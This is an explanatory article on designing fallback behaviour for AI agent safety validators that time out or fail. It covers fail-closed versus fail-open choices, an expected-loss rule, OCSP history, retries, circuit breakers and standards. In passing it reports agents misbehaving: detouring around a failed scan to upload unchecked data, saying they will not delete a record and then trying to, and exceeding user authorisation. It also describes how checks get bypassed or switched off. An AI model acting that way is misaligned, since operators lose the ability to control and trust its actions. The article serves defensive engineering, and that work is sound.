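# Failover and fallback for AI agent safety checks that stop responding

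## What a safety check is and how it can fail to answer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries out the decision. Agents can work alone for hours, writing and debugging code, managing email and calendars, or shopping for goods, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST. When NIST asked industry for advice on agent security, it limited the request to systems that make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. That limit is sensible because an agent's bad decision may already have moved money by the time anyone reads the log, whereas a chatbot's bad answer stays text on a screen until somebody acts on it.

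The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (such as an upload function) and gives its arguments (such as the file and destination). A surrounding program, the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. A safety check, or validator, is a component that judges an agent's proposed action before the harness carries it out and returns a verdict.

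The example throughout is a company's agent that has to send a report to an outside service. It must first scan the report for sensitive data, then confirm that it has authorisation, then upload the report. The scanner stops responding, but nothing else is wrong. The agent has authorisation, the upload tool works, and somebody is waiting for the report.

The example comes from *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a fault-injection study on tasks of this kind. Developers build agents to get around broken tools, so an agent whose scan fails may try again, pick a different tool or put together a new sequence of steps, including one that goes straight to the upload. The user gets the uploaded report whether or not the scan ran. Even if a written procedure puts the scan first, Ma and colleagues point out that an instruction to scan is not evidence that a scan took place.

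### Where the check sits

An enforcement point is the place in the program that an action must pass through to take effect. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* describes a typical one. When the agent sends a request to an outside system, a gateway intercepts it and passes the contents to Model Armor, Google's screening service. If Model Armor blocks the request, the connection ends; otherwise the request continues to its destination, and the reply goes through the same screening.

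In this arrangement the gateway is the enforcement point and Model Armor is the validator. The distinction matters because the validator can go down while the gateway keeps running, and then the gateway's settings determine what happens to the report. The enforcement point can fail too. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, warns that a crash in the authorisation component must not leave the robot's controller executing the model's raw commands. It makes the check a mandatory part of the path to the motors, so the robot does not move if the check does not run.

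A validator can judge only the actions that reach it, and many may not. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and sort the actions on them into checked, bypassed and prevented. A gateway covers the tool calls that pass through it. Five of the paths, including jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler and background processes that outlive the tool call, bypass checks placed anywhere outside the operating system's kernel. A sensor in the kernel observes nearly everything, but its records carry no content, so they could show that a file left the machine but not whether it held customer names. Most of this comes from analysis rather than testing, as the test workload exercised four of the 15 paths. For the report upload, even a perfect plan for scanner outages does not cover an upload that is never sent to the scanner.

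### Rules, classifiers and language-model reviewers

The simplest validators are fixed rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define theirs, which they call gates, as a function:

$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

The function calls no model and writes nothing, and it always returns the same result for the same call and database. In the airline test, one gate looks up a reservation's fare class, timing, insurance and flown segments before it lets the agent cancel the booking. Such rules take little compute and are easy to audit, but someone has to be able to write the policy as a test on data. That is hard for a report scanner, because a pattern can find a string shaped like a password but can't determine from the shape alone whether the password is live or a placeholder in a manual.

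Small classifiers use a trained pattern instead of a hand-written one. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives two examples from Meta: Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter model that labels text against a list of harm categories, and Prompt Guard, a smaller model that detects only attempts to manipulate another model. Both perform worse on input unlike their training data. Their categories are also fixed at training time, so a company that wants to add one, such as unreleased product plans, has to retrain the model.

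A language-model reviewer is given its policy in plain language at the time of each check. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model a 106-line policy file and had it screen what developers typed to a coding agent before the text reached the agent's model. This checks input rather than a tool call, but a scanner for outgoing reports would work the same way. On 927 test prompts, the reviewer blocked 96.5% of the sensitive ones and 3.0% of the harmless ones. With the same policy file, Llama 3.1 8B blocked only 64.1% of the sensitive prompts, so performance depends on the model as well as the policy.

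Real systems combine several checks. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, describes a coding agent in which fixed rules settle most actions first. A model checks the rest and gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow. The model reviews the action again, reasoning at length, only if the first answer is yes.

The three types differ a lot in how much has to work for them to return a verdict. A rule can run inside the agent's own program without a network. A language-model reviewer is usually a remote service, and it can fail because of its queue, its quota, its maximum input length or a reply that the calling program can't parse.

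### Four outcomes

A request to a validator can end in four ways: allow, deny, ask a person, or no verdict. Many validators offer only the first two. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) criticises that two-way output for not separating actions that should be refused from actions that only need a question, and replaces it with execute, ask or refuse. Park and colleagues have a similar third option, review. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) adds corrective feedback, for example when a call lacks a required user ID. The agent may revise the call and try again up to a set limit, after which the system blocks it permanently and sends a person the full history. A validator that returns any of these responses is working.

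The outcome is "no verdict" when a validator times out, errors, is unreachable or returns something unreadable. This outcome gives no information about the action being checked. If the validator was checking a report, for example, the report may contain no sensitive data or be full of bank details.

A wrong verdict is a different failure from a missing one, and all validators produce some. In Anthropic's tests, its reviewer let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Park and colleagues counted 13 missed detections and 17 false alarms. The calling program can't distinguish a mistaken "allow" from a correct one, so no plan for outages can catch it. The program can detect a missing verdict if the programmer wrote code to look for it.

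When there is no verdict, that code must either block the action, which is called failing closed, or let it run, which is called failing open. If the scanner is down, a system that fails closed doesn't send the report, and one that fails open sends it unscanned. Park and colleagues block on every error because, they reason, a leak is irreversible while a false alarm only annoys a developer. In Reddy and colleagues' design, if a gate crashes, the harness records the error and runs the original call, so that bugs in the gates don't cause new false blocks.

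The choice can also depend on the error. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues when Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal fault, but in blocking mode it still reports quota and permission problems as errors. An operator who tested only the quota case could wrongly conclude that an outage would also produce an error.

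### Why no verdict comes back

The causes matter because, when a check returns no verdict, the calling program receives only a status code, an exception, or no response at all, and has to work out what happened. Anthropic's *Error reference* for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists most of the common forms these failures take.

| Cause | What the calling program receives |
|---|---|
| Overload | A refusal with a server error code, such as 529 from Anthropic's service |
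| Timeout | Nothing, until the program's own deadline passes |
| Exhausted quota or credit | A refusal, often with code 429, that concerns this customer's allowance |
| Unreadable reply | A successful response whose contents do not parse |
| Input too long | An error, or a normal response with a "skipped" marker in it |
| Network loss | An error from the program's own network software: connection refused, reset or timed out |
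| Check switched off | No error, and often no sign of any kind |

Whether a check times out depends partly on the limit the caller sets. Park and colleagues set a limit of 10 seconds for a reviewer whose median response took 669 milliseconds and whose 95th percentile was about 2.4 seconds. With a two-second limit, more than one check in 20 would have ended without a verdict even on a healthy server. The default limit for a model request in Claude Code is ten minutes, which is a long time for an upload to hang. Until the limit is reached, the caller can't tell a slow scanner from one that has failed.

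A safety check can run out of quota for reasons that have little to do with the agent. Google Cloud allows Model Armor 1,200 queries a minute per project by default, and all applications in the project share that quota. The scan of one report can therefore fail because an unrelated program is sending many requests. Ma and colleagues describe the same pattern with a shared scanning service, where the failure is dangerous because the upload service is separate and stays up.

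Language-model reviewers are especially prone to unreadable replies because they write their verdicts as text. Park and colleagues asked for replies in JSON, a standard data format, and got valid JSON 834 times out of 927. Their stated design blocks anything that fails to parse, but in the test a looser fallback parser extracted the decisions from the other 93 replies. Without it, one check in ten would have produced no readable verdict, even though nothing was down. Two of the other three models they tried returned valid JSON every time, so the problem is avoidable.

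A program can mistake a text that is too long to check for a clean one. Google Cloud's Model Armor limits its filter for manipulated prompts to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), its sensitive-data filter to 130,000 tokens, and any file to 4 MB. A filter returns `MATCH_FOUND` if it finds something, `NO_MATCH_FOUND` if it finds nothing in a text within the limit, and `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` if it finds nothing in a longer text. A program that blocks only on `MATCH_FOUND` will treat the skipped text as clean, and sending the same file again gives the same result.

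Google Cloud added the explicit marker on July 28, 2025, according to its *Model Armor release notes*. In June 2025, its *Model Armor overview* still warned that over-long input made detection less accurate without returning an error, so a caller could not tell a partial check from a full one. The caller received an ordinary verdict, possibly a wrong one, when the result should have counted as no verdict.

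An absent check is the hardest to notice. As of October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* explained that if the filter was down or too slow, the request would still complete with code 200, the ordinary code for success. The only sign was an error object in the response with the message "The contents are not filtered". Operators can also remove checks on purpose. Anthropic documents a Claude Code mode that turns off most of the tool's permission prompts and safety checks. A check can also run without being enforced. According to Google Cloud, the command that connects Model Armor to Google's agent platform turns on an inspect-only mode by default. If the operator doesn't change that setting, the scanner logs violations but doesn't block them.

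Fixed rules avoid most of the failures in the table but have others of their own. The rule checker in *LEANGUARD* (2026) cannot always determine what a proposed call would do. A general shell command could do almost anything, and the cost of a market order without a price is unknown in advance. In such cases the checker fails closed. *AuthGuard-R* rejects commands when a required field is missing or when its information about the world is out of date. A verdict can also go out of date because it covers only one version of a file. If the agent edits the report after a successful scan, the verdict does not apply to the new version. Ma and colleagues treat that scan as void, though the authorisation may still be valid.

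Another safety system can also stop a reviewer from answering. Claude Code's reviewer reads the conversation so far, and Anthropic notes that a separate filter sometimes refuses the reviewer's request because of something earlier in that conversation. The agent then gets a denial, with a note that this is not a judgment on the action.

### What a system can do next

A fallback chain is the ordered list of things a system tries after the primary validator gives no verdict. For the unscanned report, the candidates are these:

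- Retry: send the report to the same scanner again, usually after a pause.
- Backup validator: let a second check decide when the primary one cannot, a switch that engineers call failover.
- Review queue: put the upload on the list of actions waiting for a person's decision.
- Automated remediation: have software act without a person, to restore the scanner, contain the agent or undo an upload that has already gone out.
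- Stop: end the task and leave the report where it is.
- Proceed: upload the report unscanned.

A fallback chain may have only one step. Park and colleagues go straight to blocking the action, and Reddy and colleagues to executing it. Longer chains use retries, backups or people first, but retries and backups can run out and people may not respond, so every chain must end by either stopping or proceeding.

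## Theory: whether to allow, block or hold an unchecked action

Security engineers have had a standard answer to the choice between stopping and proceeding since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, including fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Everyone starts with no access, and the protection system grants it only when there is a reason to. In the passage, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in the university lecture slides *Principles*, Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965 and defend it by comparing mistakes. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, which someone soon notices, while a faulty mechanism for refusing people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed.

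The same reasoning applies when a scanner stops responding. Without a verdict, the report has no permission to go out, so it isn't sent, and somebody asks why it hasn't arrived. The failure is harder to notice if the report goes out unscanned, because it looks like any other. A related principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a scanner may well be unavailable. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing an earlier verdict to save time, because the permission may have changed since.

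Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency. The lock keeps out thieves but lets people escape a fire, so even this example accounts for the harm that a refusal can do. Weighing that harm against the harm of allowing an action requires estimating both.

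### The expected-loss rule

Let *p* be the chance that the unchecked action does harm, *L* the size of the loss if it does, and *B* the cost of blocking it. Allowing the action costs *p* times *L* on average, which gives a simple rule:

$$\text{allow if } pL < B, \qquad \text{block if } pL > B$$

Suppose one unchecked action in 1,000 is harmful and that blocking any action costs 5 dollars in delay. The table applies the rule to the report upload and to an ordinary file read, using made-up losses.

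| Action with no verdict | Chance of harm, *p* | Loss, *L* (dollars) | Cost of allowing, *pL* (dollars) | Cost of blocking, *B* (dollars) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 5 | Block |
| Read a file | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 5 | Allow |
| Read a file when someone may have caused the outage | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | 5 | Block |

In an ordinary outage, the system should block the upload and allow the read, so a single setting for all actions is wrong for one of them.

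Few operators know *p*, but they can work out the break-even chance, *B* divided by *L*, and judge whether *p* is above or below it. The break-even chance is 1 in 10,000 for the upload and 1 in 20 for the read. An operator who can't tell whether *p* is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000 can still decide both cases, because both values are above the break-even chance for the upload and below it for the read.

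The last row of the table changes only *p*. What matters is the chance of harm given that the check returned nothing, and that can be much higher than the usual rate. Let *h* be the share of all actions that are harmful, *a* the probability that the check gives no verdict on a harmful action, and *q* the same probability for a harmless one. Bayes' rule gives:

$$p = \frac{ha}{ha + (1-h)q}$$

If the outage has nothing to do with the action, *a* equals *q* and *p* stays at *h*, which is 1 in 1,000 here. If *a* is 111 times *q*, *p* rises to 1 in 10. That could happen if ordinary faults stop the scanner from responding to 1 harmless request in 1,000 and an attacker stops it from responding to 1 harmful request in 9. *a* can also exceed *q* without an attacker. For example, a report that is too long for the scanner gets no verdict, and long reports have more room for customer records.

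The system can also hold the action and wait. Say that waiting costs *D*, and that the validator comes back with a correct verdict in that time with probability *r*. If it doesn't come back, the system still faces the original choice, so the expected cost of holding is:

$$D + (1-r)\min(pL, B)$$

If *D* is 1 dollar and *r* is 0.8, holding the upload costs 2 dollars, less than the 5 dollars for blocking it. Holding the ordinary file read costs 1.02 dollars, about ten times as much as allowing it.

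The rule works badly for rare, ruinous losses. A 1-in-10-million chance of losing 50 million dollars has an expected cost of 5 dollars, so the rule treats it the same as a short delay that costs 5 dollars. A company that would go bankrupt from that loss should treat the risk as worse than the delay.

### Unanswered queries in web browsers

Browser makers spent more than a decade on a version of this problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to an encryption key. The certificate authority that signs it can revoke it early, for example if someone steals the key. Browsers used to check for revocation by asking the authority's server, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If the server didn't answer, browsers accepted the certificate, which engineers call soft-fail, another name for failing open. The alternative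 was to reject the certificate, which they call hard-fail, or failing closed.

In ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, described routing browsers through a program that answered every revocation query with a server error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign that anything was wrong. Firefox 3.6 removed the mark of a higher-grade certificate, which Langley didn't notice until a reader pointed it out. Chrome 12 on Windows showed the same warning it used for pages mixing secure and insecure content, and Langley expected many people to ignore it.

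An attacker with a stolen key has to intercept the victim's traffic to use it. Someone who can do that, such as the operator of a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, can usually block the query to the authority too. In the formula above, *a* is close to 1 while *q* stays small. Langley's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) compares soft-fail to a seat belt that may work 99% of the time but snaps in a crash.

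Old verdicts also cause trouble. A website can pass on the authority's signed answer itself, and an answer from before the revocation stays valid for days, as Langley pointed out in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Langley also noted that soft-fail does help when someone emails a victim a malicious program signed with a stolen key, because the sender usually has no control over the victim's network and can't block the query. Failing open therefore protects against attackers who can't stop the check from responding. That condition is hard for an agent's scanner to meet, because the agent's own requests can use up the quota or exceed the length limit.

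Langley still thought hard-fail was unworkable. Hotel Wi-Fi login pages often need a certificate but block the query that would check it. An outage at one authority would also take down every site that relied on it, so attackers would have a reason to flood the authorities' servers. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* disagreed, reporting that GRC's staff had used Firefox's hard-fail option without a problem since it first appeared. That is decent evidence that hard-fail works for a few people on good networks, but it doesn't address the risk of attacks, because the servers become a worthwhile target only once most browsers depend on them.

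Browser makers eventually changed the check so that they rarely had to make the choice. From 2012, Chrome's developers planned to send browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance. An attacker would then have to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one query during an attack. The difficulty was the size of a complete list, which Langley estimated in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) would take 39 MB and might reach 300 MB within five years. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compressed list of all roughly four million revocations that needs an average download of 300 kB a day. Firefox has used it on desktop computers since version 137, updating it every 12 hours and checking it locally. Chrome's list covers about 1% of revocations.

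Live queries are being phased out. The industry's standards forum voted in August 2023 to make OCSP optional, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, turned off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown, because each query reveals to the authority which site someone is visiting.

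Langley's preferred solution in 2011 was a certificate that expires within days, so that an authority can "revoke" it by not renewing it. A six-hour outage at the authority would then not matter. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made 160-hour certificates available to any site owner who asks for them (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). The default is still 90 days, and the industry-wide maximum will be 47 days from March 15, 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

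People who run agents can copy both ideas for some checks. A gateway can keep a local list of withdrawn permissions and banned destinations, so that a network fault leaves it with a slightly old answer instead of none. An agent's authorisation can expire after an hour unless a validator renews it, which lets work continue through a short outage and stops it in a long one. Scanning a report is different because nobody has judged a new report yet, whereas a revocation list covers certificates that somebody has already judged.

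### The case against blocking everything

The cost of blocking adds up over an outage. If an agent attempts 10,000 ordinary file reads while the scanner is down, blocking them all costs 50,000 dollars on the figures above, while allowing them all leads to expected losses of 1,000 dollars.

Failing closed also gives anyone who can take down the validator a way to halt every agent that depends on it. *AuthGuard-R*, the robot design, lists a related attack in which false warnings keep a robot stopped or going round in circles without ever putting it in an unsafe state. Failing open instead helps someone who wants to get a particular action through. The operator has to decide which threat to worry about more, and the answer may differ between a hospital's delivery robot and a bank's payment agent.

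People may also get rid of a check that keeps stopping their work. Under another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely. Langley feared that one long outage under strict checking would make website owners reconsider using encryption at all. A user who turns off an agent's scanner, or starts approving every prompt unread, loses the protection even when there is no outage.

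Some actions are dangerous to leave half done. An agent changing a server's password may have cancelled the old one but not yet set the new one when its validator stops responding. Blocking the next step then locks everyone out. The operator can avoid this by having the validator check the whole sequence before it starts, or by approving in advance a way to finish or reverse it.

Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* questions whether denial is safe outside the setting Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, which was protecting information. In that setting, if the system refuses Alice a second file, she still has the first and is no worse off. When software runs physical equipment, however, a refusal can leave people without control of something that is already moving, heating or falling.

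One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. Attackers flooded its internet connection, so the heaters couldn't contact their central server. They rebooted and retried in a loop until the heating shut down. Without this automatic recovery, the heaters would have kept running despite the attack. After a freezing week, the only remedy was to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall. Massacci also cites the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, in which anti-stall software overrode the pilots. That comparison is looser because the software was acting on faulty sensor readings, not deciding whether to grant access.

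### Safe states and trusted controllers

A safe state is a condition in which the system can wait without causing further harm. The report agent can easily reach one by leaving the file on disk. Switching off is not safe for a heater in a Finnish winter, and an aircraft in flight can't simply stop.

The Simplex architecture is a control-engineering design for machines that can't simply stop. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes its two controllers, a complex one that performs well but is unverified and a simple one that is verified and can override it. The complex controller runs the machine most of the time. A monitor lets each of its commands through only if the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety afterwards. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over and keeps the machine safe until the complex one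 is fit to resume. Engineers therefore have to prove only that the monitor and the simple controller work, however the complex controller behaves.

The monitor can fail too, so a cautious design requires it to send a regular signal to keep the complex controller in charge. If the signal stops, the simple controller takes over. This is a form of failing closed, but the system keeps working.

This is hard to do with agents. An engineer can use physics to work out which states an aircraft can recover from, but no such equations exist for a half-finished change to a customer database. Yu and colleagues call adapting it to agents an open question, because an agent's failures come from errors in probabilistic reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit mistakes in logic.

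Experiments by Yu and colleagues also show why the simple controller can't just be the agent with an instruction to stop. They gave seven language models four tasks, with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. In one run, an agent refused in writing to delete a patient's record, then repeatedly read the patient database and tried to run code that would remove the record. In another, an agent correctly calculated an average, then repeated the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. Both patterns appeared in several models, though four tasks are too few to tell how common they are. If the validator is down, the harness itself has to withhold the tools, because an agent may still act after saying it won't.

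### What three designs do

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway that denies every tool call on the machine if its language model isn't loaded, runs out of working memory or locks up. It keeps denying them until the model recovers. The check runs in the core of an experimental operating system, where it intercepts calls that agents make through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Five fast layers apply rules, and a slower one uses the language model to score the call as safe or dangerous.

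Son's measurements are a good reason not to fall back on the rules alone. In a test with 37 dangerous calls, the full gateway let 7 through, and the gateway without its model let 27 through. But the outage policy ignores *L* and *B*, so it treats an attempt to read a harmless file like an attempt to wipe a disk. The gateway is also stricter when the model returns no verdict than when the model classifies a call as dangerous with 80% confidence. In the latter case, the gateway logs a warning and lets the call continue to the last set of rules. By the expected-loss rule, this makes sense only if a missing verdict implies a more than 80% chance of danger.

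The gateway can also slow down without failing. All the agents on the machine share one queue, which handles about 2.8 calls a second, so one busy agent can hold up the rest. Son includes the deny-everything behaviour in the system's test suite, but discloses six system calls that can reach data or messages without passing the gateway, and these stay open even when it denies every tool call. A smaller problem is that the published algorithm logs every denial except those caused by a missing model, although Son describes the audit log as recording every decision. If the running code matches, an operator who uses that log to reconstruct an outage won't find the calls the gateway blocked because the model was missing.

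*AuthGuard-R* also fails closed, but with a few exceptions. A robot blocked from continuing its delivery may still take certain actions that its operators authorised in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each action. These are needed because a gripper should release a hand it is crushing but not a heavy box it is holding over a stairwell. The exceptions also have to work when the main gate fails, and the design lists an emergency controller as a separate trusted component.

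The evidence for *AuthGuard-R* comes from a working gate, which rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that language models proposed in live trials. The emergency list is still a proposal. For the report agent, a similar list might include saving a draft, releasing a lock on a shared file and alerting the owner, because allowing these actions carries little risk.

*Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps a mobile phone network running when its language model times out, because stopping the network would cut off callers. The model revises the network's overall plan every few minutes, and faster controllers without a language model carry it out in cycles of 10 milliseconds to one second. After a timeout, the fast controllers continue with the last validated plan. The planning layer retrieves the most recent approved policy from its memory, and the system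 logs the timeout for an operator.

In this case the planner has failed and the check still works. A local gate lets each step through only if measures such as predicted risk, uncertainty, resource use and the number of cells affected are within set limits. Otherwise the controller takes a smaller step, waits or rolls back. When He and colleagues simulated the network without this gate, energy use, control traffic and the number of actions increased more than in any other version they tried. They did not simulate a timeout of the language model.

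Continuing with an old plan is reasonable as long as the plan still fits the conditions, as a radio power setting from five minutes ago probably does. But a scanner can't judge today's report from yesterday's approved one. An agent can therefore follow this policy during an outage only for work that a validator has already approved, and only until that approval goes out of date.

### What standards and law require

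NIST's SP 800-53, the main US government catalogue of security controls, leaves much of the choice to the organisation. Under control SC-24, "fail in known state", the organisation specifies which failures it is planning for, what state the system should enter and what information the system must preserve. Under SI-17, "fail-safe procedures", it lists failure conditions and a procedure for each. NIST's examples of such procedures include alerting an operator, restarting the system and doing nothing.

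SC-7(18), "fail secure", is firmer. If a device that protects a system's boundary fails, the system must not enter an insecure state. This control clearly covers a crashed gateway. It less clearly covers a working gateway that lets reports out unscanned because the scanner behind it is down, since the gateway itself hasn't failed. NIST includes SC-7(18) and SC-24 in its baseline for high-impact systems, but SI-17 is in none of its baselines.

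Massacci found a similar gap in a 2011 catalogue in which the US Department of Homeland Security told organisations to select a failure mode, such as fail open or fail closed, but didn't say how. An organisation could select one with the expected-loss rule and record its estimates of *p*, *L* and *B*, so that an auditor could at least challenge them.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that only uploads company reports would not normally count as high-risk. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them and halt them in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Article 15(4) requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Neither article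 specifies whether a particular action should go ahead when the safety check has not returned a verdict.

Under the Act's original timetable, both articles were to apply from August 2, 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2027 to AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

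## Theory: retries, backup checks and the capacity of a human queue

Holding an action is useful only if a verdict is likely to arrive in time. A system can make that more likely by retrying the validator, switching to a backup or asking a person. Each of these takes time and can fail, sometimes in ways that prolong the outage.

### One upload with 30 seconds to spend

Suppose the company allows 30 seconds between the agent's request to upload the report and a decision. The table shows one way to divide that time, using made-up limits.

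| Step | Starts by (seconds) | Ends by (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the report, with a 5-second limit | 0 | 5 |
| Wait up to 1 second, then scan again | 5 | 11 |
| Wait up to 2 seconds, then scan a third time | 11 | 18 |
| Try the backup validator, with an 8-second limit | 18 | 26 |
| Save the report, add the upload to the review queue and notify the agent | 26 | 30 |

Nobody can read a report in four seconds, so the last step puts the upload on hold and frees the agent to do something else instead of waiting for a person.

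Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large services running, recommends that each service in the chain pass on the remaining time with each request. If a server with a 30-second deadline works for 7 seconds and then calls a second server, it allows that server 23 seconds. If the second server uses 4 of them, it allows the next one 19. Fixed limits at every step waste work. In one of Google's examples, a server with two seconds left allows the next one 20, so the next one processes a request whose sender has already timed out.

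A late verdict on a report can still be useful. If the scanner's "deny" comes back after the gateway has switched to the backup, the gateway should block the upload whatever the backup returns. A late "allow" can release a report from the review queue if nobody has edited it since.

Amazon Web Services' *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* bases the time limit for a single attempt on the share of healthy requests that the caller is willing to abandon. If that share is 0.1%, the limit is the response time that 99.9% of requests meet. If a service nearly always takes the same time, the limit needs some padding, because otherwise a slight slowdown would make every request time out. What the timer covers also matters. One Amazon system had a limit of about 20 milliseconds, and some requests timed out after each software release because the timer included setting up a new secure connection.

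Very long time limits cause a different problem because hung requests tie up threads. Google's chapter gives the example of a service with 1,000 worker threads, each of which handles one request at a time. Normally 1,000 requests arrive per second and take a tenth of a second each, which keeps 100 threads busy. If 5% of requests hang and the limit is 100 seconds, the hung requests alone need 5,000 threads. The service then fails about 80% of all requests, although only 5% had a problem. A gateway that waits minutes for a dead scanner could run out of threads in the same way and delay agents that are only trying to read a file.

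### When and how to retry

A retry helps when the fault is brief or random, such as a lost network packet. It can't help if the report is too long for the scanner or the gateway lacks permission to call the scanner, so in those cases the gateway should go straight to the next step.

Repeating a scan is safe because a scan changes nothing, but repeating an upload could send the report twice, since a timeout doesn't prove that the first attempt failed. The usual remedy is for the sender to attach a unique token to the request, so the receiving service can recognise and ignore a repeat.

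Under exponential backoff, the caller waits longer before each new attempt, up to a cap. If *b* is the first wait and *C* is the cap, the wait before retry *k* is:

$$w_k = \min(C,\; b \cdot 2^{k-1})$$

With a first wait of 1 second and a cap of 8, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 8 seconds. But if 500 agents lose the scanner at the same moment, they all retry together. Jitter spreads the retries out by making each wait random, for example between zero and *w<sub>k</sub>*, which is why the table lists waits of "up to" one and two seconds.

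Few programmers seem to add jitter to their retries. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) examined 113 retry settings from 23 popular Python projects. Only one used jitter, and 35 retried with no delay. The search tool missed many hand-written retry loops, so the true shares may differ.

### How retries multiply

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose the scanner's client library makes three attempts, the gateway calls the library three times, and the agent calls the gateway three times. One report then produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 scans. Five layers would produce 243, the figure AWS gives for a database under a stack of five services.

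These are worst cases, in which every attempt fails. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, each layer makes up to *n* retries and there are *d* layers, Mehan and Saluja's upper bound on the load, as a multiple of normal, is:

$$\left(1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^n\right)^d$$

With three layers and two retries each, the load is at most 1.4 times normal when 10% of attempts fail, 5.4 times when half fail and 27 times when all fail. Retries therefore add the most load when the scanner is least able to handle it.

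Mehan and Saluja also simulated a chain of five services running at half capacity, and made 60% of requests fail at three of them. Three retries with backoff and jitter lowered the share of requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 41.5%. The retries, many of which had no chance of succeeding, took places in the queue from new requests. The load rose to only 1.34 times normal, far below the bound of 10.3, because full queues turned requests away. Even their own adaptive limit on retries did slightly worse than no retries in all three scenarios. None of the scenarios had the rare, brief faults that retries suit best, so the results are a warning about retrying during long outages and don't show that a single retry is a mistake.

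AWS usually advises retrying at only one layer. For the report, that should be the gateway, which has access to both the scanner's errors and the time left. The agent is also a layer that can retry, but it is easy to overlook because its retries come from the model's choices, not a settings file. The gateway can return a status that means "on hold, do not resubmit" and treat further requests for the same upload as duplicates.

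A retry budget limits the total number of retries. Google suggests, for example, allowing 60 retries a minute for a whole process, after which failed requests are not retried. AWS's software uses a token bucket, which lets callers retry freely until their tokens run out and then limits them to a fixed rate.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts off calls to a failing service altogether. It has three states, and the names follow electrical wiring, in which a closed circuit carries current:

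- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** the breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the service.
- **Half-open:** after a set time, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed it closes, and if they fail it opens again.

In Mehan and Saluja's simulation, the circuit breaker opened when half of the calls failed and stayed open for 30 seconds. When two services slowed down together, 63.7% of requests succeeded with retries and the breaker, compared with 55.1% with the same retries alone.

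When the breaker is open, each check returns immediately without a verdict instead of waiting for a timeout, which leaves most of the 30-second budget for the backup. The gateway still needs a separate rule for handling the report. If that rule is to fail open, every report goes out unscanned until the breaker closes. The breaker should count only faults in the scanner itself. Otherwise one agent with a folder of over-long files could cut off scanning for everyone.

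AWS prefers token buckets to circuit breakers because a breaker puts the system into a separate mode that is hard to test and can delay recovery. If a breaker is set to stay open for 30 seconds and the scanner recovers after one, the breaker keeps blocking calls for another 29. This delay is a fairly small drawback for a safety check that fails closed.

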